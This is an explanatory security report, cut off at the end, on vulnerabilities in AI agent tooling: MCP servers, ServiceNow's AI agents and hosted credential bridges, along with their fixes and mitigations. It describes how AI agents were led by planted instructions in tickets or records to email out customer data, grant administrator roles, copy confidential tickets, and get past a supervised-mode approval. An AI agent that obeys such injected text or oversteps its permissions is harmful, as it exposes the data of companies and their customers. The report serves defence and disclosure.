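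It is unsafe for a program to build a query by inserting a customer's message into a half-written command and sending the whole string to the database. Only punctuation marks where the message begins and ends. If the message itself contains the right punctuation, the database can read it as ending early and run the rest as a command.

The safe pattern is a parameterized query. The program sends the command with a blank where the message belongs, and sends the message separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database stores the message as plain data, whatever punctuation it contains. OWASP, the software security organization, has recommended this as the top defense against SQL injection for over a decade.

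Trend Micro illustrated the danger with another support desk. Tickets marked "pending" might go through a check for planted instructions, while an agent treats those marked "open" as ready to handle. An attacker sends a message that, through the injection, adds a second ticket to the database, already marked "open" and containing instructions. An agent with an email tool later reads this ticket as a normal entry and sends the attacker a file of customer data.

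The attacker in the Supabase demonstration did not need SQL injection, because any customer can write a ticket and the agent read it directly. In Trend Micro's scenario, the SQL injection bug lets the attacker choose where the text is stored. A system may screen text from the public form but trust its own records, so text that bypasses the screening is more dangerous than the same text submitted through the form.

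Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on June 11, 2025. Anthropic had archived the server two weeks earlier. It replied that a flaw in an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no patch. The reply is understandable, because Anthropic had clearly labeled the code as an example not meant for production. But people had already copied the code more than 5,000 times, and Trend Micro thinks many copies are in production, though it did not count them.

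Archiving code does not end its use, as downloads of a similar server show. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) reports an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's example server for Postgres, which Anthropic had deprecated in July 2025. In August, one of the server's packages still had 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems often download packages repeatedly, so the number of users was probably much smaller. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed the flaw in its own version of the server.

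The Postgres server was supposed to allow only reads, but the injection let Datadog's researchers run any statement. A developer can guard against such a bug by giving the server a database login without write permission. The database then rejects writes even if the server lets a harmful query through. Supabase's read-only mode uses this method.

### When the tool accepts a whole query

Parameterized queries work only if the command and the data stay separate until they reach the database. One of the SQLite server's tools accepted a complete query from the agent. If the agent had already pasted a customer's message into that query, the server received a single string and had no way to separate the customer's text from the rest.

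Trend Micro's suggested patch adds a separate field for the data and rejects any query that contains a semicolon, which separates SQL statements. This stops anyone from adding a second statement, but it also rejects harmless queries that end in a semicolon. The model must still put the customer's text in the data field. Trend Micro also recommends a list of permitted table names, because a table name is part of the command and can't be passed as data.

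A tool that does one job is easier to secure than one that runs any query. A tool for adding a ticket can take a subject and a message from the agent and insert both into a query that a programmer wrote in advance. The model never writes SQL, and the tool can set every new ticket to "pending" itself. But someone has to build a tool for each job, whereas a single tool that runs any query lets a developer ask the agent for almost anything. Supabase's MCP server includes a tool that runs any query, so its safety depends mainly on the permissions of the database role it uses.

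Vendors sometimes restrict who can reach a flaw without fixing it. The network and security company Akamai found an SQL injection flaw in an MCP server from the data company StarTree. In response, StarTree added an optional OAuth login for connections over the web. The login makes the flaw less severe by shutting out strangers who connect directly, but it does not help when a signed-in agent repeats a stranger's text.

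### The Git server: a path not confined to its folder

Git records the history of a software project, usually on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's Git server lets an agent run common Git commands. When developers start the server, they can name the one repository it should work on. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* reports that this setting had no effect on most calls. Each call also named a folder, and the server opened that folder without checking it against the setting. An agent could therefore work on any repository on the machine.

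Cyata, a security company, found two related flaws. A tool for creating repositories accepted any location, so an attacker could turn an ordinary folder into a repository and have the agent read private files in it. The server also passed some text from the agent straight to Git, which can treat such text as an option that changes what a command does. An attacker could use this to overwrite files.

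To confine a path safely, a server must work out the folder's true location before checking it, and then refuse it if it is outside the permitted folder. A path can start with the permitted folder's name and then lead back out of it, so a server that compares only the beginning of the text can still open the wrong place. For the text passed to Git, Anthropic's fix rejects anything that begins with a hyphen, which marks an option, according to *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. If the text passes, the server confirms that it identifies something in the repository's history before running the command.

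The Git server caused this damage without an administrator key. A local server normally runs with the file permissions of the developer who started it, which cover much more than the one folder it needs. The operating system can restrict a program to chosen folders, and doing so here would have greatly reduced what the missing check exposed.

When the agent also had Anthropic's Filesystem server, which can write files, an attacker could use the two servers together to run code on the machine. Some code editors let their agents write files without that server. Cyata's claim that the flaws worked in any configuration is true of reading and deleting files, but not of running code, which required a way to write files. The files that the agent read went into the model's context, not directly to the attacker, who would have needed another tool to get them out.

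OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the missing path check as medium severity, at 6.4 out of 10. It records no effect on the server itself but a high effect on the confidentiality and integrity of other systems, which is typical of a confused deputy.

### Six months from report to fix

Cyata first reported the unchecked path and the repository tool on June 24, 2025. A day later the report had the status "informative", which in vulnerability-reporting programs usually means that no fix is needed. On July 6 Cyata sent a second report, which covered overwriting files and running code. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24, accepted it on September 10 and committed a fix on December 17. Cyata advises users to install version 2025.12.18 or later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) covered the findings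 when Cyata published them on January 20.

Cyata does not explain the first decision, but a reviewer who pictured a person choosing every argument could easily have missed the risk. A person who runs Git on their own machine can already open their own repositories and delete their own files, so an unchecked path gives them nothing new. It becomes a security flaw when a model chooses the arguments after reading a web page or a bug report that someone else wrote.

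Anthropic still maintained the Git server, so users could get the fix by updating. Users of the SQLite server have to find out for themselves that their copy is vulnerable and then repair it.

### Why a familiar bug matters more behind an agent

Programmers have known about SQL injection and unconfined paths for decades. In an ordinary web app, they find the places where outsiders can enter text, such as forms, and check the text there. With an agent, almost any document can become such a place. A stranger who writes a file that the agent reads can influence the arguments the Git server receives, even though the developer may regard that server as a private tool.

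Stored text is read later, often by an agent with different permissions. The agent that saves a ticket may be able to do little else, while the agent that handles it the following week can send email or query customer records. Trend Micro compares this to a known attack on websites in which one visitor leaves hostile code on a page and the site serves it to later visitors. An operator can see the risk only by tracing the text from one agent to the other, because separate reviews may show that the agent exposed to the public has few permissions and that the more powerful one reads only internal records.

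Input checks do not fully close this route. A parameterized query stores a hostile message exactly as the attacker wrote it, which is safe for the database because it will never run the message. The next model to read the message has no equivalent protection, since instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether this could be fixed. Some compared it with old telephone networks, which stopped callers from imitating control tones by moving the signals to a separate line. Others replied that a model is useful because it can interpret any text, so a strict separation would remove much of its value.

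Another proposal in the thread leaves the model alone and changes its permissions. Whenever an agent reads a user's text, it should keep only those permissions that the user also has. If A is the agent's authority and U₁, U₂ and so on are the permissions of the people whose text it has read, the agent may use only:

A ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ …

In the Supabase demonstration, the customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. Under the commenter's scheme, the agent would have been limited to those same actions after reading the ticket. It could not have opened the token table, but it also could not have looked up the customer's account in another table to investigate a genuine complaint. The commenter allowed an exception for data that a simple program has first reduced to a harmless form, and expected the scheme to be extremely hard to get right.

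Another commenter suggested having one model read the tickets and another query the database, with ordinary code between them enforcing fixed rules about what could pass. The code might pass on a ticket number and a category, for example, but never the customer's own words. Cursor could not work this way because it kept everything in one context, and the commenter saw this as a reason not to connect it to a live database at all.

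### Checking schema, range and context

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that servers check the inputs of every tool call against a schema, expected ranges and the context in which the data will be used. The schema lists the fields a call must contain and their types, the ranges set limits such as a maximum length, and the context covers the tool's purpose and how its operator has configured it.

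The NSA gives the example of an agent that does mathematics. An attacker changes a side parameter so that the tool reads or writes files, while the mathematical input and output both look valid. Similarly, in the cases above, simple checks often pass and the problem is apparent from the context.

| Call | Schema | Range | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git: a folder outside the permitted repository | Passes, because the path is text | Passes if the path has a normal length | Fails, because the folder is outside the configured one |
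| Git: an option in place of a version name | Fails if the schema excludes options | Passes if the text has a normal length | Fails, because nothing in the repository's history matches |
| SQLite: a query with an added command | Passes, because the query is text | Passes unless the query is unusually long | Fails only if the server knows which commands the job needs |
| Supabase: a query for the token table | Passes, because the query is valid | Passes | Fails only if the server knows that the developer asked about tickets |

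The Git server could have checked the context with a few lines of code, because the developer had already specified which repository to use. Supabase's server receives a query but not the conversation that led to it, so it cannot check whether the query fits the request. The host could do that, or the operator could give the server a database role that cannot read the token table. The narrower role is more dependable because no program has to infer what the developer meant.

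The NSA also advises developers to block or restrict forwarding a parameter when its source is ambiguous or may be a user. Following this advice strictly behind an agent would block much useful work, because a model that has read a stranger's ticket may draw on it in any later call, and the server receiving the call cannot tell whether it has. The server could use labels that travel with the data, such as those GitHub's server now attaches, if hosts preserved them from one server to the next. Without such labels, operators can apply the advice most easily to tools that cause serious harm when misused. For instance, they can require a person to enter the recipient of an email that contains customer records.

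## ServiceNow: a chat interface that could start AI agents

A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run their internal services, let a stranger start an AI agent and choose whose permissions it used. In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, a developer had started the agent, and a stranger's text then misled it. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, found the ServiceNow flaw (CVE-2025-12420) in October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher.

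The flaw arose because all customers shared one secret and the identity check required only an email address. Costello judged that these weaknesses alone exposed little. But with AI agents available, an attacker could use them to take over a company's whole installation. The case is therefore a good test of AppOmni's claim that agents "significantly amplify" the impact of traditional security flaws.

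### Why a ServiceNow account reaches so far

Employees use ServiceNow to report computer problems, order equipment and look up help articles. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports that 85 percent of Fortune 500 companies use it. The security company Snyk notes that companies also use it for human resources, customer service and security operations. One customer's installation, called an instance, can therefore hold personnel files, health information and financial records alongside ordinary support tickets.

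An attacker with an administrator's account could read or change nearly all of this. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalog, ServiceNow also rated the possible harm to connected systems as high.

### A shared secret and an email address

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants and starts a matching "topic", a workflow that a developer wrote in advance for a task such as resetting a password. Employees can also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, so they can file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow.

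ServiceNow has to identify which program sent each outside message and which employee wrote it. It keeps a settings record, called a provider, for each connection. In the type of provider involved here, the outside program authenticates with a fixed secret. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person in the chat with a ServiceNow account.

ServiceNow later added providers so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own. These providers used the same unchanging secret in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could contact any instance where they were active. If the sender supplied an employee's email address, ServiceNow treated the conversation as that employee's, without asking for a password or multi-factor authentication.

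The shared secret and the weak email check together let anyone on the internet pose as any employee whose email address they knew. With the secret alone, a stranger would still have been an unidentified outsider to Virtual Agent. If each customer had had its own secret, the weak email check would have endangered only companies whose secret had leaked. Single sign-on, the central login a company requires for its other software, offered no protection because the chat interface bypassed it.

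### What an impostor could do with scripted chat

Costello called the risk at this point "relatively minimal", because Virtual Agent could only follow paths that developers had written. The best attack he found was to impersonate a trusted colleague and have the chatbot pass an improper request to a human support worker. This worked only if the company offered live support and the worker believed the message. Replies went to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not answer follow-up questions.

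His estimate depends on which topics a company has written. A topic that approves purchases, for example, would be more useful to an impostor than one that files tickets.

### What the agents added

ServiceNow's product for AI agents, Now Assist AI Agents, lets outside agents send requests through an interface that requires a ServiceNow login. The interface converts each request into a Virtual Agent message, and a built-in topic then starts the requested agent. Costello found that the ordinary chat interface, which did not require the same login, could also reach this topic.

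An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it, which an impersonated administrator did. According to Costello, the general understanding was that someone first had to deploy the agent to a channel with Now Assist turned on, so customers had reason to think that attackers couldn't reach their agents.

ServiceNow also shipped example agents to every customer who installed the product. One of them, the Record Management agent, had a tool that could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and their roles. Costello used it to create an administrator account without logging in, and then logged in with that account.

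The tool ran in supervised mode, in which an agent must get approval before it acts. But the agent asked for approval in the same conversation, where ServiceNow treated the attacker as the administrator. The attacker could not see the request but could still approve it. Supervised mode can catch an agent that has misunderstood a genuine user, but it can stop an impostor only if the request goes somewhere the impostor does not control, such as the real employee's phone.

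| | Scripted chat only | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an attacker could impersonate | Any employee with a known email address | Any employee with a known email address |
| What the attacker could do | Use the company's topics or send a message to a support worker | Use any active agent that the impersonated employee could run |
| Whether an employee had to be fooled | Yes, in Costello's example | No |
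| Effect of not seeing replies | Prevented a real conversation | Small, because the agent carried out the steps itself |
| Worst result Costello described | A misleading request to a support worker | A new administrator account |

### How much of the damage came from the agents

AppOmni's claim holds in this case, but much of the amplification came from one tool's permission to create a record in any table. A scripted topic with the same permission would also have been dangerous. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

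The model turned a request in plain words into a series of actions and used the result of one step in the next. This mattered because the attacker could not see any replies. With scripted chat, a developer would have had to write that sequence beforehand.

The comparison is imperfect because ServiceNow created the faulty providers to support agents. Without the agents, this shared secret probably would not have existed, so introducing them helped cause the flaw and also made it more serious.

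AppOmni, which sells a security product for ServiceNow's agents, also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time. There is no agreed way to rank such flaws. Code injection, a much older kind, can do comparable damage, and *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports three such flaws with the maximum severity rating. ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher 9.3 out of 10 and confirmed AppOmni's central claim, that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

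### The fix, the versions and the delay

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. On October 30, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts and emailed its customers. It replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

| Application | Affected versions, according to AppOmni | First fixed versions |
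|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in the catalog gives 5.0.26, not 5.0.24, as the first affected version of the agents application. Both sources list the same fixed versions.

ServiceNow reserved the identifier on October 28 but did not publish the entry until January 12, 2026, shortly before AppOmni's report came out. Until then, only customers could read ServiceNow's short advisory, according to The Stack. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers with their own servers time to update.

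ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in January. Misuse could have been hard to spot because ServiceNow handled an impostor's requests under the real employee's identity. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* that someone seems to have used a separate bug, in another ServiceNow interface, to access customer data.

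Costello described ServiceNow's changes as "point-in-time fixes", because customers can recreate the same weaknesses in their own providers and agents. He recommended requiring multi-factor authentication whenever a provider links an outside person to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation even if the attacker had the secret. Changing the setting is not enough, so administrators must also make sure the linking script performs the check. The measure suits an employee on Slack better than an outside agent working alone, since a person has to supply the second factor.

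He also advises companies to review new agents before they go live and to turn off those that nobody uses. ServiceNow can flag active agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. The advice about unused agents is relevant here because the Record Management agent could endanger even a company that had never used it.

### Agents that could enlist other agents

Costello had already found another weakness in the platform, which did not require an attacker to impersonate anyone. The Hacker News (2025) reported it in November. ServiceNow's agents can pass work to each other through a feature called agent discovery. If one agent cannot complete a task, a program called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent on the same team. By default, both of the available language models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team, and each published agent was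 discoverable.

In his test, Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read those of other users. He created a ticket with instructions for agents in its description, and an administrator then asked an agent to categorize it. The agent could do little itself, but it followed the instructions and called on the Record Management agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

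By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had made the request, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. This made them confused deputies. An agent's effective reach also depended on its teammates. If U stands for the permissions of the user who starts the agent, and P₁ to Pₙ for what the tools of each discoverable agent on the team can do, the reach is roughly:

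U ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ)

Someone reviewing only the categorizing agent would have seen P₁, the ability to read and summarize tickets. For an administrator, U covers nearly everything, so the agent could do almost as much as the whole team. BodySnatcher was worse in one respect, because the attacker could choose U by entering a different email address.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply is accurate, since agent discovery is meant to let agents hand work they cannot do to other agents. But the riskier arrangement was the default, and according to Costello, many administrators did not know that their agents were on a team.

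### The settings each side recommends

AppOmni mainly recommends reducing the number of agents that can reach one another. If a company gives each task its own team, an agent that reads strangers' tickets cannot call on one that edits records. In Costello's test, this would have left the categorizing agent with only its own tools. In October, ServiceNow removed the Record Management agent, which had copied the ticket in that test, but customers can build others like it.

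ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes access lists that determine who may start an agent, and warns that these lists do not limit what the agent can do afterward. By default, the agent runs as the user who started it. The protection from this form of per-user delegation depends on identifying the user correctly and on that user having modest permissions.

ServiceNow has since added role masking, which addresses the second of these conditions. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only those that the user also holds. If M is the set of permissions in the approved roles, U in the formula becomes U ∩ M. An administrator can then start an agent that runs without administrator rights.

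Role masking would probably have kept the agents in Costello's tests from granting anyone the administrator role, if their lists left that role out. It might not have protected the confidential ticket, because an agent that edits tickets needs a role that lets it read and change them.

Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that role masking arrived in December 2025 and that administrators must configure it for their agents. It also depends on a system-wide setting. If that setting is off, agents inherit all of the user's roles, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026. Masking does not apply to an agent that runs under its own fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. Companies choose this option when an agent needs more permissions than the people who start it, so masking may not cover the agents with the most power over their users'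 data.

Both companies recommend supervised mode for tools that take sensitive actions. It is more useful here than against BodySnatcher because the approval request goes to the real administrator, who may notice that categorizing a ticket shouldn't involve editing another one. As with Claude Desktop's prompts, this works only if the administrator reads the request. AppOmni also advises companies not to turn on a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

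ServiceNow has since also started turning on its prompt injection filter by default, according to its *Now Assist release notes*, though Costello's attack worked with the earlier protection enabled.

ServiceNow has also found excessive permissions in its own agents. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports chief technology officer Pat Casey's account of a 2025 internal security test in which staff persuaded an agent for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. Cross attributes the result to a gap in permissions, not a failure of the model. An agent that answers questions about pay needs to read salary records but not edit them.

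## Hosted bridge services that hold many customers' credentials

ServiceNow used the same secret for every customer, so one leak endangered them all. A hosted bridge service can create a similar danger even if each customer has its own credential, because the service keeps all the credentials in one place. Three such services had security problems in 2025. Intruders stole customers' tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot. Security researchers gained control of thousands of MCP servers that the company Smithery hosted. Asana, which makes project management software, found that its new MCP server could show one customer's data to another.

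### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and no agent

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect Drift to their other accounts, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. Many of these connections used OAuth tokens, which Salesloft stored.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Larsen and colleagues judged that the intruder's main aim was to collect credentials. The intruder also stole tokens for Drift's email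 connection and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. BeyondMachines noted that Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Both may be accurate, since 700 organizations could be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* and Google agree that the problem did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were valid, so Salesforce accepted them.

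A headline in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". Drift uses AI, but the intruders made all the calls directly with the tokens, without an agent. The case therefore shows the effect of privilege concentration alone.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which draws on an investigation by Google's security company Mandiant, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from several repositories. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so the security of its AWS environment depended on GitHub, and each customer's Salesforce account depended in turn on that AWS environment. SpecterOps thinks most customers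 never saw these dependencies and regarded Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

After Salesloft published these findings in September, CyberScoop reported that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. A service that acts for customers while they are away has to store their tokens, but it can encrypt them separately and limit which of its programs can read them, so someone who breaks into one part of the service does not get them all.

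### What the intruder took from Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed timeline of the theft of its data. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent the next few days studying how the company organized its data and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

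Customers sometimes paste keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The break-in at Salesloft therefore put Cloudflare's customers at risk, including some who may never have heard of Drift.

Drift's access to Cloudflare's data was probably also too broad, though Cloudflare did not publish the permissions it had granted. A chatbot that passes on visitors' questions may need to create a contact or look up one visitor's case, but it probably does not need to export every case. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs and to avoid using administrator accounts for vendors. A narrower token could have protected Cloudflare's support cases, but the intruder would still have held tokens for hundreds of other companies.

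### How the companies revoked the tokens

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. An application uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so revoking only the access tokens would have let the intruder get new ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. It disabled the Drift connection a week later, and all of Salesloft's other connections the day after that. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, Salesforce restored the other connections on September 7 but not Drift's.

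Salesloft at first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, after finding that the intruder had also stolen email tokens, Google advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. It revoked the email tokens and turned off the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys that Drift used to identify itself. But customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves at the service that issued it.

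On August 23, three days after the revocation and six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that it was affected. Workday, a business software company, learned of the problem the same day, disconnected Drift, and invalidated the tokens itself.

Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. The company says it has since limited privileges to the minimum each function needs, shortened sessions on its internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub.

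A similar theft began in late October at Gainsight, another business software company whose product connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the intruders had access to tokens for more than 200 organizations.

### Smithery: one hosting token for thousands of servers

Smithery ran a registry of MCP servers and hosted many of them, building them from code that developers supplied in GitHub repositories. When an agent's software connected to a server, it often sent an API key for the service the server used. In October 2025, GitGuardian, a security company that specializes in leaked credentials, described a flaw it had found in this system that June.

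Each repository's settings named the folder to use for the build. Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the repository, a flaw similar to the missing path check in Anthropic's Git server. GitGuardian's researchers could therefore read files on the machine that built the servers. One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers.

Smithery's Fly.io token was in a settings file for storing finished server packages, but it could also control the machines that ran them. Fly.io uses the same type of token for both purposes, and what a token can do depends only on the permissions of the account behind it. Smithery's token gave access to 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted MCP servers. The rest were parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. An attacker could have used the token to run code on any of the hosted servers. If it had covered only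 package storage, the unchecked path would still have been a serious flaw, but it would not have directly exposed the running servers.

To show the danger to customers, the researchers recorded traffic to one server and found an API key that a client had sent. They estimated that an attacker could have taken the secrets of thousands of customers for hundreds of services, though they did not collect all those secrets. An attacker could also have added prompt injections to the results that the servers returned to agents. GitGuardian reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

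GitGuardian reported the flaw to Smithery on June 13. Smithery replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw the next day, then completed the fix on June 15. This speed is an argument for hosted services, because one repair protected every server on the platform, whereas each copy of Anthropic's SQLite server needs its own repair. A company that puts a gateway in front of its agents' tools faces the same trade-off, since the gateway is easier to fix but concentrates risk in one place.

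If an intruder had found the flaw first and taken customers' keys, Smithery's repair could not have recovered them, and customers would have had to replace them one service at a time. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers use long-lived API keys to reach other services, although the protocol's guidance recommends OAuth.

### Asana: one customer's data shown to another

Asana released its MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that people could use AI applications to search and change their projects. Asana warned users on its *MCP Server* page that the beta version was experimental and might have bugs. On June 4, Asana found a bug that could have shown information from one customer's account to another customer's MCP users. The bug appears to have been there since the release, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers. If so, the exposure lasted about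 five weeks.

Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified customers on June 16, and the server was back the next day. Until then, the public status page had mentioned only "maintenance", according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* gives Asana's figure of roughly 1,000 affected customers out of more than 130,000. That is under 1 percent, probably because few customers had tried the new server. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the figure may include many whose data no one else received.

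No attacker was involved, and Asana had no sign that anyone had viewed another company's information. It still asked customers to review what they had received from the server and delete anything that was not theirs, so a company whose data had leaked depended on other customers to notice and delete it. Customers could also ask Asana for logs to check whether their data might have been exposed.

### How a bridge can mix up its tenants

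Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report, according to Lyons of the technology news site The Register. The security company Adversa AI says the server reused stored results without checking again which tenant had made the request. Asana has not confirmed this, and a session-handling error could have had the same effect.

Tenant isolation means that one tenant's requests never return or change another tenant's data. The main system can enforce it by checking every request against the user's permissions, but a bridge service may answer some requests without contacting the main system. To save time, it may keep a copy of a recent answer in a cache and file it under a label called a cache key. Suppose the key K contains only the tool and its arguments:

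K = (tool, arguments)

An agent at one company asks for the tasks in a project called "Launch". The bridge fetches them with that company's token and stores the answer. An agent at another company then asks for the tasks in its own project called "Launch". The tool and arguments match, so the bridge returns the first company's tasks. The main system would have refused to give them to the second company, but the bridge never asked it. A safer key also identifies the tenant and the user:

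K = (tenant, user, tool, arguments)

The cache key has to include the user because two employees of the same company may have different permissions. Even then, the bridge could return a stored answer to someone who has since lost access to the project it came from. The bridge can prevent this by checking the user's permission before returning each stored answer, or reduce the risk by deleting stored answers quickly.

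A bridge can also confuse two sessions, which are its records of ongoing connections, including who signed in. It may then contact the main system with another tenant's token. Because the token is valid, the main system returns that tenant's data. GitHub's lockdown mode had a related fault when it reused the first user's connection for everyone's checks. Testing with one account will never reveal such a mistake, so tests need at least two tenants making requests at the same time.

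Asana's server depends on a separate data store. In November 2025, Asana (2025) reported that an outage of a Cloudflare storage service had caused errors for about 100 users of its MCP server. The report covers a different fault from the one in June and does not explain what went wrong then.

Asana has since replaced the beta server, which it scheduled to shut down on May 11, 2026. Asana says the new version's access tokens expire after an hour and work only with the MCP server. An agent can do no more than the user who authorized it, but each authorization covers every tool, including any that Asana adds later. These limits make a stolen token less useful, but they would not prevent an isolation fault, which can occur even when every token is valid.

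### What would have limited each case

Some of the usual advice for protecting tokens would have helped much more in one case than in another.

| Measure | Salesloft Drift | Smithery | Asana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bound to the sender | Could have blocked use from the intruder's machines | Could have blocked use of the hosting token from outside | No effect, because nobody stole a token |
| Short lifetimes | Little effect while the intruder had working refresh tokens | Would have limited how long stolen customer credentials worked | No effect for tokens, but a short cache lifetime could help if the cache was at fault |
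| Separate credential per tenant | Already in place for customers' Salesforce accounts | Could have limited a stolen hosting token to one server | Useful only if the server always used the right credential |
| Customer-side revocation | Available, but many customers learned of the theft too late | Available where customers could replace their own API keys | Could have stopped further exposure |

The best evidence for binding tokens to their sender comes from Okta, a login services company that used Drift. The intruder tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Zscaler, a security company that also used Drift, had information about many of its customers exposed, according to CyberScoop.

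This protection requires the vendor to publish the addresses it uses, the other service to support the restriction, and the customer to set it up. Before the attack, Drift had already published its addresses and Salesforce already supported the restriction. Okta says the setup took significant effort and that many other online services do not offer the feature.

A stronger method binds the token to a cryptographic key, using a standard such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The application signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the receiving service rejects the token without that proof, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the intruder had entered Drift's cloud environment, so the protection would have depended on whether Salesloft kept the private keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Neither method stops someone who can send requests through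 the bridge service itself.

Short token lifetimes would have done little to prevent the Drift theft. An access token that lasts an hour is enough for an export that takes three minutes, and a refresh token can replace it when it expires. Regularly replacing the credentials behind each connection helps more. Cloudflare now does this every week. The intruder first logged in there about four and a half days before the export, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between the two. But Salesloft would have held the new credential too, and an intruder still in its systems could have stolen it.

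Giving each tenant a separate credential would have helped most at Smithery, where a token for a single server would have exposed only that server's customers. The build system needs to publish new servers, but it could have used a token that only allows storing packages. At Drift, customers already had separate tokens for their Salesforce accounts, and the intruder took many of them. Separate credentials protect tenants from one another only if a break-in does not expose all of them.

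A customer can revoke a bridge service's access without waiting for the vendor, as Workday did, but this helps only if the customer knows there is a problem. Cloudflare could have disconnected Drift at any time, but it learned of the misuse only after the theft. Cloudflare recommends alerts for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places, which could prompt a customer to act before the vendor sends a notice. Cloudflare's data was exported in three minutes, so an alert for a large export might have come too late, but an alert for the first unfamiliar login would have given the company more than four days' warning.

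## Default cloud identities given to agents

A cloud platform usually issues temporary credentials to an agent running on it, so the agent needs no stored key like the Fly.io token that exposed Smithery's servers. These credentials belong to an identity, and if the developer does not choose one, the platform assigns a default. In 2026, security researchers reported that the default identities on Google's and Amazon's agent platforms had far more permissions than a single agent needed for its job.

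### How running code gets an identity

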